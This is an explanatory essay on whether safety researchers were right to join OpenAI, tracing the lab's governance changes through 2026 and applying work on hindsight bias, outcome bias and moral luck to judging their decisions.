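# Were safety researchers right to join OpenAI and other AI labs that later changed course?

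## Who joined, what changed and who left

Since about 2016, people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have taken jobs at the companies building it, hoping to make it safer. Many of them went to OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later released ChatGPT. A good number left in 2024, some saying publicly that safety had become less of a priority there. People in the field have argued since then over whether taking the jobs was a mistake.

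In this debate, a safety researcher is someone whose technical or policy job is to reduce serious harm from advanced AI systems. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. A single project can be both alignment and capabilities research.

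The main argument for working inside a lab is access. Alignment methods need testing on powerful models, which few organisations own, and the people who decide when to release a model may listen to a colleague more readily than to an outside critic. But hiring talented and well-regarded people also helps a lab move faster and look more trustworthy, even if it later ignores them. Which argument is stronger depends largely on what kind of organisation the lab is, and OpenAI has changed its form more than once.

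### The nonprofit, 2015–2018

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and listed donors who had together committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) later reported receiving far less, $137 million in cash donations plus computing credits, and recalled that the lab had no products or revenue.

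The first wave of safety researchers joined OpenAI between 2016 and 2018. Dario Amodei arrived in 2016 and rose to vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela became vice-president of safety and policy. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) gives both titles. Paul Christiano worked there from 2017 to 2021, according to *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026). He helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs.

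In 2018 the lab published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI declared that its primary duty was to humanity. It also made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first, which would typically mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter gave fair warning to recruits who objected to capabilities research. It said that OpenAI meant to stay at the cutting edge of capabilities, because it thought policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough alone, and that it expected to publish less of its research over time.

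### The capped-profit company, 2019–2020

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board, a design OpenAI (2019) called "capped-profit". First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Employees and investors signed agreements that the Charter came before their financial stake. The company had about 100 people, divided among capabilities, safety and policy. It planned to develop technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to leave the question of how to earn a return until after it had built safe AGI.

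That plan lasted about a year. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. According to Fortune (2019), OpenAI sought outside money partly because its rivals' parent companies ran their own cloud businesses, so those rivals did not pay market rates for server time. Fortune's other reason was Musk's decision in early 2018 to reduce his support. OpenAI later said that by 2020 it had to show its technology could make money before AGI in order to raise more capital, so it built its first product.

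The second wave of recruits joined in 2019 and 2020, while this was happening. They included Beth Barnes, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later founded METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The Amodeis left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues.

### Products and Superalignment, 2021–2023

People who joined OpenAI in 2021 and 2022 came to a company that already had customers. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to lead alignment work. William Saunders joined him as a researcher, Rosie Campbell worked on safety and policy, and Daniel Kokotajlo came in 2022 to work on governance and forecasting. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023. Campbell later testified that while she was there, the company became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products, according to the local news site Piedmont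 Exedra.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to align systems smarter than people. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and OpenAI pledged it a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Most of the existing alignment staff moved to the team, and a fourth wave of recruits, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, joined them. OpenAI was clearly no longer a research charity, but it had just made its most concrete public promise of safety resources yet.

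### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Four of its six members made the decision: Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo (a technology executive), Tasha McCauley (an entrepreneur) and Helen Toner (a policy researcher at Georgetown University). The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023) but gave no examples. Staff protested, and Altman returned five days later. Altman and Bret Taylor then told employees that the new board would consist of Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, with Microsoft as a non-voting observer. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

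Accounts differ on how far safety concerns led the previous board to remove Altman. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the removal resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the previous directors, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale concluded that those directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

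Sworn testimony from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI supports the finding about trust and makes it seem more serious. McCauley said the directors had real doubts about whether they could believe their chief executive. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, described him telling different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. None of this contradicts WilmerHale, but directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them also cannot rely on what he tells them about safety, so disputes over trust and safety are less distinct than the summary suggests.

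The reversal probably mattered more to safety staff than the cause. Since 2019 OpenAI had pointed to the nonprofit board as the body that could overrule commercial pressure. The board had now used its greatest power, and most of the directors who used it were gone within a week. Campbell testified that she worried the replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

### Departures and a new corporate form, 2024–2026

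Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team the same month, less than a year after announcing it. Saunders and Kokotajlo also left that year. Campbell left too, after the company closed the AGI Readiness team, where she had worked on the risks of AGI and ways to reduce them. More safety staff have left since.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The corporation would have run and controlled the business, leaving the nonprofit to do charitable work in areas such as health and education. Former staff objected, including Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. He saw "red flags" and feared that having a well-funded charity alongside it would free the business to become a normal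 company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The announcement followed talks with the offices of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. The conversion went through on 28 October 2025 on terms set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The table compares the result with the 2019 arrangement.

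| | Capped-profit company, March 2019 | Public benefit corporation, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped, at 100 times the investment in the first round | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial share | Everything above the caps | 26% of the equity, and more if the share price rises over tenfold in 15 years |
| Control | Nonprofit's board controls the company | Nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
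| Money against mission | Only board members without a financial stake vote on conflicts | On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission |
| Safety committee | None announced | A committee of the nonprofit can halt a release |

The new terms have weak points. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so few people could overrule that board from outside. The nonprofit would lose its powers if it stopped holding a special class of shares, though only its own board can give those up. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the conversion, the nonprofit has also lost one power outright, the authority to govern AGI itself once OpenAI develops it.

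Christiano, one of the earliest recruits, returned in September 2026 to join the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He presented his appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices.

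### What counts as drift

Drift is a lab's movement away from the safety commitments, resources or governance it had when a person joined, so the baseline depends on when that person was hired. OpenAI's move to a capped-profit structure was a large change for someone hired in 2017, but it was already in place for someone hired in 2021. A lab can drift without breaking a contract or acting in bad faith, and it may have good reasons for doing so.

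Commitments are the easiest of the three to check because they are written down, but their wording can mislead. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) went through the company's tax filings and found that the latest one had dropped the word "safely" from the mission. The new wording, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, is the mission the Charter had already stated in 2018, so the edit is weak evidence that the company itself changed.

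The promise to stop and assist a rival is a better test. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, noticed that it does not appear in the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026. In that document, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote only that the company expects periods of working with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The older promise has not formally lapsed, because the agreement with California obliges the corporation to publish the Charter as the principles it will use. But the promise is weaker now that management has left it out of its newest statement of principles.

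The clearest sign of a change in resources (people, computing power and time) is that OpenAI closed two safety teams in 2024. Closing a team does not always end its work, and Campbell testified that members could look for other jobs in the company. But she said she found none that would let her do the work she wanted to do, which suggests that at least some of the teams' work stopped.

OpenAI's governance, meaning who can overrule management for the sake of safety, has weakened in some ways and strengthened in others. Investors' returns are no longer capped, and the events of November 2023 showed that the nonprofit had less authority in practice than on paper. But the safety committee's power to stop a release is more specific than anything in the 2019 announcement, and OpenAI has now made written commitments about that power to two state governments.

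### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies that it has abandoned its mission. In December 2024, the company wrote that its earlier changes of wording and approach served the same goal of benefiting humanity. When the conversion closed, the board's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the organisation was still dedicated to "that same mission".

Its main argument is about money. In 2015 the founders believed that progress would come chiefly from top researchers' ideas and that supercomputers mattered less. By 2019 they had concluded that the best systems would need ever more computing power, and they estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. Donors gave $137 million in cash, less than 2% of that. Investors could supply the rest, but they expect a return. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman repeated the point under oath in 2026,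 testifying that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports testimony from the former director Shivon Zilis that the founders had already considered several alternative structures for raising money in the early years. Altman told staff in 2025 that the profit cap had made sense when a single AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many.

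The arithmetic is hard to fault if OpenAI had to train frontier models itself, which was a premise of the Charter from the start. Campbell disputed that premise in cross-examination. She accepted that commercial AI products need enormous computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The need for capital also explains less than OpenAI claims. In December 2024 the company tied that need to a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, but ten months later it had ordinary shares for investors and the nonprofit was still in control. A shortage of capital in 2019 also does not explain why OpenAI closed safety teams in 2024, when it was much richer.

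A goal as broad as benefiting all of humanity is also compatible with almost any structure and almost any safety budget. OpenAI can therefore sincerely hold to its mission and still have drifted from the means of pursuing it that people relied on when they took the job.

### Musk v. OpenAI as a source of evidence

Until 2026, most of what outsiders knew about events inside OpenAI came from company statements, social media posts and press reports with unnamed sources. The trial of Musk's lawsuit, held in a federal court in Oakland from late April to 18 May 2026, added sworn testimony and cross-examination. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in February 2018. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves. He wanted $150 billion redirected to charity and the for-profit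 structure undone. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was attacking a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

The testimony needs some care because both sides chose witnesses to help their case. Musk's lawyers called Campbell. Campbell and McCauley described things they had seen, but David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, gave opinions based on facts he had to assume, including that Altman released a model without a safety review. Schizer's opinion that a board should not tolerate such conduct is not evidence that it happened.

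The nine jurors, whose role was advisory, took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit purpose, because the claims had missed a three-year deadline. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding that he had sued too late.

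## Deciding what counts as a sound decision

Even if a court had ruled that OpenAI betrayed its purpose, the ruling would not have settled whether a researcher was right to join in 2017 or 2021. People who argue about that tend to treat three questions as one: whether joining turned out well, whether it was reasonable given the evidence the researcher had, and whether it was reasonable given the evidence they could have found by asking.

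These questions can have different answers. A recruit might have had good reason to trust the lab based on everything she had read, even though one call to a former employee would have changed her mind. The job might still have turned out well.

### Facts, evidence and beliefs

The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a closely related distinction between three senses of "wrong" in *On What Matters*, and The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not knowing everything that matters* quotes his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong if our beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were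 true. "Ought" has the same three senses.

Frank Jackson, another philosopher, devised a case that shows all three at once, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Living with Uncertainty* retells it. Jill, a doctor, must choose among three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best for him, Jill believes that B would be best, and the available evidence favours C. So she ought to prescribe A given the facts, B given her beliefs and C given the evidence. If she prescribes B and the patient gets worse, her belief explains her choice but does not make it medically sound. It would also be unfair to blame her for not prescribing A, because nothing she could have consulted pointed to it.

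In a second version of the case, from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, Jill knows that B is a partial cure. She also knows that one of A and C is a complete cure and the other is poison, but she has no evidence about which is which. A conscientious doctor prescribes B, although she knows that either A or C would cure the patient completely. Finding out later that a better option existed therefore does not show that someone chose badly. A researcher who took a modest university post because a lab job might have done either great good or great harm could be right for the same reason, however the lab later behaved.

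Parfit also imagined three doctors, whom *Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011), a summary of his chapter, describes. The first gives a treatment that is almost certain to save the patient, as he justifiably believes, but the patient dies. The second gives a treatment that is sure to kill, believing without justification that it will save the patient, who also dies. The third acts on the same unjustified belief, but the patient lives. Neither intentions nor results show which doctor decided soundly, since all three meant well and the first doctor's patient died while the third's lived. Only the first decided soundly, because his belief was justified. The same test applies to the safety researchers who joined OpenAI, almost all of whom meant well.

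The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes the evidence available from the evidence available to the person deciding. This matters for job applicants because lab employees knew things that no outsider could have learned. But a standard that counted only what an applicant happened to have read would reward people for not asking. A decision is therefore sound if it was reasonable given the person's options and the evidence she had or would have had after a reasonable amount of asking. How much asking is reasonable depends on the effort it takes and on the stakes. Someone who believes that a company may build the most dangerous technology in history can fairly be expected to spend a few days talking to people who have worked there, but not to obtain the board's minutes.

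The same article in The Philosophers' Magazine raises a difficulty for any standard of this kind. Asking what someone ought to do "given only" certain facts seems to require a world in which no other facts matter, and there is no such world. For instance, a promise binds differently if the person made it under duress, and the fact that they promised doesn't show whether they were under duress. This is a good objection to treating the evidence as though it were the whole world. It has less force if the comparison is with a sensible person who has that evidence, knows it is incomplete and allows for what might be missing, as doctors and investors have to do every day.

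Parfit's scheme also does not supply a morality, because he defined all his senses of "wrong" through an "ordinary" sense that he left undefined. Some critics of the labs think it is wrong to help build their AI systems at all, whatever good an employee might do there. These critics could accept every estimate a recruit made and still condemn her choice. Careful reconstruction of the evidence can settle disputes about what she should have expected, but not whether helping to build the systems was wrong in itself.

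### Hindsight bias

To judge a recruit's evidence, we have to estimate how likely it seemed, on the day she accepted, that the lab would change course. That is hard for people who know what happened later because of hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that it had been more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on this bias in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

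Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, followed by four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage but were also told that one of the outcomes had occurred, which was false for three of the four groups. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events and 80 to 100 students each time. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. The largest was for a British victory, which students put at 34% without knowing the result and 57% when told the British had won.

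Students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The fact that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses averaged 4.3 among students who did not know the outcome, 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won, and 5.8 among those who thought the British had. Readers can easily misjudge the 2018 Charter in a similar way. Its passage on capabilities now looks like a plain warning, but applicants at the time read it next to the promise to stop and assist a rival.

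Fischhoff then tested whether people could set the outcome aside. He asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who did not know. He asked another 94 students to guess how people who had not known the outcome had answered, a task similar to judging a researcher's decision to join a lab. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points too high.

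Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, using 890 participants. They found a standardised difference, or *d*, of 0.60. This is the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread within them, and psychologists conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The same team repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found a *d* of 0.40, according to *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. But in *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil with the version from Chen's larger study and found no significant difference. Pooling all their comparisons gave a *d* of only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists another failed attempt,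 from 2024.

The size of the effect in this kind of experiment is therefore uncertain. The better reason to take it seriously is that researchers have also found it in a range of other settings. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), mentions work on medical diagnosis, patents, court cases and safety engineering, among others.

Still, defenders of the recruits cannot dismiss a criticism just by calling it hindsight bias. Suppose a critic now says that drift at OpenAI looked 60% likely in 2019. If Fischhoff's average applied to such a case, which nobody has shown, the fair figure would be around 50%, and that would still have been a serious warning.

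### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is rating a decision by how it turned out when nobody could have known the result. People can judge unfairly in this way even when they remember the odds perfectly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tried to isolate this bias by telling participants the odds, so that they could learn nothing about the risk from the result.

In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania judged 15 medical cases. One concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students saw the case twice, once with each outcome, and rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and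 −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, the gap was 0.70 points.

Baron and Hershey found the same bias in four more experiments, with samples of 41, 40, 29 and 111. Two of the results are especially relevant to career choices. In one experiment, participants used a scale from −30 to 30 to rate decisions about bets with stated odds. They rated a gamble 9.9 points higher when it paid off, and they rated a decision 5.0 points higher when the option the person had turned down went badly. In the experiment with 111 students, each imagined that a classmate was choosing card decks for both of them, then said whether they would let the classmate choose again. Some classmates drew from a deck of unknown composition, lost, sensibly switched to an ordinary deck, and lost again. Others drew from the unknown deck, won, and switched for no good reason. Students became more willing to trust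 the winners and less willing to trust the losers, although the losers had reasoned better.

The replication evidence is firmer here than for hindsight bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their main hypotheses in advance and gave the bypass case to 692 people online. Each participant saw only one ending, as people usually do in life. The results are below, with the effect sizes they calculated for the same case in the 1988 study.

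| Who chose the operation | Average rating if it succeeded | Average rating if it failed | *d* in 2023 | *d* in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The two sets of effect sizes are not strictly comparable, because the students in 1988 saw both endings and some remembered their earlier answers. The newer study also used a single medical scenario, so we can't tell from it how strong the bias is when people judge a career. Still, the average fell substantially for an identical decision, from 1.81 to 0.45, and the debate about OpenAI has no stated odds that could limit the bias.

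Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. When the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable first sign that something was wrong with the decision. That is why governments investigate space-shuttle accidents and seldom investigate successes. OpenAI's drift is likewise a good reason to look into what recruits knew or could have learned. The more we learn about that, the less the result adds to our assessment of their decision.

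Participants in the two studies disagreed about whether outcomes should count when judging a decision. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students, and seven said outcomes should not count, though as a group those seven had shown the bias anyway. In the 2023 study, only 44 of roughly 700 people said outcomes should not count, and they were biased too (*d* = 0.64). Most of the others thought outcomes *should* count. They answered after rating the decision, so some were perhaps justifying their ratings. They may also have meant it, and serious philosophers have agreed with them.

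### Moral luck

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* traces the modern debate to papers by Bernard Williams in 1976 and Thomas Nagel in 1979. Most people accept that we can morally assess someone only for what depends on factors under her control, which the encyclopedia calls the Control Principle. Yet we routinely break it. We judge a murderer more harshly than someone who tried just as hard to kill and missed, although a gust of wind may have caused the miss.

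Williams's best-known example was a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. He cannot know beforehand whether he has the talent. Williams thought only success could justify the choice to the painter himself, but some failures would count against it more than others. If an injury on the journey ended the painter's career, the project would never have been tested. If he painted for years and the work was poor, he would have been wrong about the talent he had gambled on.

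The safety researchers also took a risk on the belief that people inside a lab could keep it careful, which they could not verify. If they were wrong, other people would suffer much of the harm. OpenAI's change of course was arguably a failure of the project's main premise rather than a mishap like an injury on the journey. On Williams's view, that failure could leave a researcher unable to justify a choice that had looked reasonable.

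But whether insiders can steer a company is partly a matter of evidence. A recruit could have looked at how other companies had treated their internal critics, or asked who had the power to delay a product. To the extent that this would have cast doubt on the premise that insiders can steer a company, relying on it already makes her decision less sound under the evidence-relative standard. It is hard to see how flaws in the premise that no reasonable enquiry would have revealed could make her reasoning any worse.

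Some philosophers also reply that luck does not change how blameworthy a person is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman accepts that a successful murderer is responsible for a death and an unsuccessful one is not. He holds that the successful murderer is to blame for more things, but not to a greater degree. Parfit likewise held that blame does not depend on luck, and he rejected the compromise view that luck adds a little.

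We can judge the decisions to join without settling that dispute. Even if Williams was right that a bad result deepens a person's guilt, the result could not have improved the advice a good friend would have given her on the day she got the offer. Anyone with the same evidence and options should have received the same advice, whatever happened later. Moral luck is a theory about blame, which is separate from the quality of a decision. Results may also change what a person owes afterwards. A researcher whose work helped a reckless product reach the market may have a stronger duty to speak up or help repair the damage than a colleague whose project had no effect, even if both were right to take the job.

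Luck also determines who receives an offer, from which lab, and who knows a frank former employee, which is a problem for anyone who applies the Control Principle consistently. The evidence-relative standard allows for this luck, because it only requires judging people's decisions by the evidence and options they had, including those they owed to luck.

### The order of work

In a review, Fischhoff reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct an earlier point of view might work. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions beforehand reduced outcome bias. Both findings suggest reconstructing the recruit's point of view and intentions at the time before weighing the result, though this doesn't guarantee a fair verdict.

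Assessing whether someone's decision to join was sound starts with the day they accepted the offer. The usual mistake is to treat "joining OpenAI" as one decision that many people made. Even the year can be too imprecise. Someone who accepted in February 2019 did so a month before the capped-profit company existed, and an applicant in December 2023 knew about the board crisis, which an applicant in October could not have foreseen.

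The next step is to list what the person had seen by that date and what she would have learned by asking reasonable questions. Documents from before the date are safer sources for both lists than later reporting, though later reporting is easier to find and better organised. Meuer and colleagues (2022) point out that hindsight bias affects written work such as Wikipedia articles as well as individual judgement, so a history of OpenAI written after 2024 may make the drift look more foreseeable than it was. The sworn testimony of 2026 about the directors' distrust of Altman is useful evidence about 2023, but it counts against someone who joined that year only if she would have been told about that distrust.

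Another common fault is to list only the warnings that came true. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Hindsight bias* argued that intelligence agencies should not escape criticism just because it might be hindsight, since better-organised agencies could have anticipated some of their mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, replied that following up every warning that had looked equally serious at the time would have been far too expensive. The two points are compatible. A fair list includes the alarms that came to nothing, the signs that the lab could be trusted, and the questions the recruit should have asked but did not. Defenders are wrong to treat whatever she failed to ask about as unknowable.

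A researcher's decision to join has to be compared with alternatives she could have chosen, such as an offer from another lab, a university post, a government job or waiting a year. Critics often compare joining with a world in which nobody built the technology, which no single applicant could bring about, or with whichever alternative later did best. Baron and Hershey's participants made the second error when they considered the results of bets people had turned down. Someone recruited in 2017 could not have joined Anthropic, because it did not exist yet. The value of each option also depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work in the same post.

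It makes sense to estimate gains and harms only after that, by asking what might have happened under each option, how likely it looked at the time, and how good or bad it would have been. Someone who already knows which outcome occurred can easily give it too high a probability. People judging the decision also tend to count gains and harms differently. They may blame one employee for everything the company did while crediting her only with her own papers, or credit her with a whole team's discoveries while ignoring what the team did for the company's products. A useful check is to imagine that OpenAI had kept every promise, with the recruit's evidence unchanged. If a critic would then have praised the choice he now calls reckless, he is judging the result. The same is true of a defender who would have called the choice naive if it had gone wrong at another lab.

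The decision to stay should be judged separately from the decision to join, because the evidence and the options change. Baron and Hershey note that an outcome can properly change what a person expects from similar decisions later. So the closure of a safety team cannot make an earlier decision to join unsound, but it is evidence for everyone deciding whether to remain. People tend to give such news too little weight. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues describe a general preference for continuing with an option one has already chosen. An employee who leaves may also lose colleagues, shares and a half-finished project.

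Observers are wrong to treat a resignation as an admission that joining was a mistake. A researcher who joined in 2021 and left in 2024 may have been right both times. Staying is a separate decision from joining, so someone who joined after careful thought may have stayed too long, and someone who joined carelessly may have had good reason to stay once she held a post with some influence.

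## Reconstructing what a recruit was told and could have known

Most of the evidence critics now cite against OpenAI came out in 2024 or later, after nearly everyone whose decision is in dispute had joined. But some of it had been in the press for years, and some was common knowledge among staff. A fair judgement of a recruit depends on which evidence was public, and which was known to staff, on the day she accepted.

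The warning signs were public, discoverable or hidden. A sign was public if anyone could have read about it at the time. It was discoverable if enough current or former staff knew of it that an applicant who spoke to several of them had a fair chance of hearing about it. It was hidden if only a few people knew of it and they had strong reasons not to tell an applicant.

### What OpenAI promised

Altman promised early recruits that OpenAI would stay a pure nonprofit, and programmers accepted much lower pay to join it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes extensively in *OpenAI #16* (2026).

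In *The truth Elon left out*, a reply to Musk's court filings, OpenAI wrote that its leaders and Musk had agreed in 2017 that a for-profit structure would be the next phase. That is a reasonable answer to Musk, who took part in the talks, but people who joined in late 2017 and 2018 had no announcement to go on. Altman may well have meant what he told recruits in 2015 or 2016. By late 2017, though, anyone who joined because OpenAI was a nonprofit was relying on a structure that its leaders already expected to change.

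The 2018 Charter added a promise that OpenAI would stop competing with a safer rival and help it, which staff called the merge-and-assist clause. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman on the idea behind it, "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". He said it mattered that AGI should go well for the world. The clause made that idea specific enough for a recruit to take seriously.

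After investors arrived in 2019, OpenAI stressed that the nonprofit was still in control. The investors' agreements supported this, and Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) quotes their warning that the company might never make a profit. According to a brief that twelve former employees submitted to a court in 2025, Altman told an all-hands meeting around the end of 2020 that the nonprofit's oversight was "critical" to putting safety and broad benefit ahead of short-term gains. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) summarises the brief. Altman also testified to the US Senate in May 2023 that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was humanity, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. The former employees' brief also mentions people who turned down Google or Anthropic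 because they trusted nonprofit oversight to keep OpenAI ethical.

A recruit could reasonably give some weight to promises made in signed contracts and in Senate testimony. Those promises did not settle whether the nonprofit's directors could use their control against management in practice, which nobody had tested before November 2023.

### The Open Philanthropy grant

Early recruits also had an outside endorsement. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, more than a fifth of the $137 million in cash that OpenAI says it received from donors. As part of the deal, the funder's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy hoped this would let it improve the lab's approach to safety and governance.

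Applicants could infer from the grant that at least one director would care about catastrophic risk. This was a good sign, but a limited one, because a funder that wants a board seat in order to improve a lab's safety presumably thinks there is something to improve. The endorsement also wasn't fully independent, since Karnofsky is Dario Amodei's brother-in-law. In later comments on Hilton's post, one person suspected that OpenAI had given senior jobs to Karnofsky's fiancée and her brother to win him over, as companies sometimes hire the relatives of regulators. Another looked up the dates of their jobs and of Karnofsky's departure from the board, and thought an ordinary conflict of interest explained the events better, and nothing seems to have come of the suspicion.

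A more serious qualification did not become public until 2026. When OpenAI created the capped-profit company, Karnofsky objected that the deal severely undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, cited in The New Yorker, he voted against it. A lawyer for the board then warned that his dissent might prompt someone to investigate the new structure, and the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI replied that several employees recall him abstaining. Either way, he did not vote for the conversion. People who joined later partly because Open Philanthropy had a director on the board could not have known that.

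### Money and the merger veto

In OpenAI's early years, executives who needed money for the lab discussed a scheme, known internally as the "countries plan", to get governments to fund it by making each of them afraid of being left out. Jack Clark, then the policy director, said Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would pay because refusing would feel dangerous. A junior researcher heard the plan at a company meeting and thought it was insane. Executives approached at least one potential donor, then dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious about it.

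Since the plan came up at a company meeting, an applicant could have heard about it from staff. She could have concluded that executives had been willing to consider something reckless to raise money, and that employees had been able to stop them by threatening to leave. The second conclusion supported the case for joining, at least while OpenAI depended heavily on a small number of researchers.

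Microsoft's July 2019 investment was public, but one of its terms was not. According to the New Yorker investigation, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the negotiations, with preserving the merge-and-assist clause at the top, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. When he confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed, Amodei read it aloud and got another colleague to confirm it to Altman. Altman says he does not remember this.

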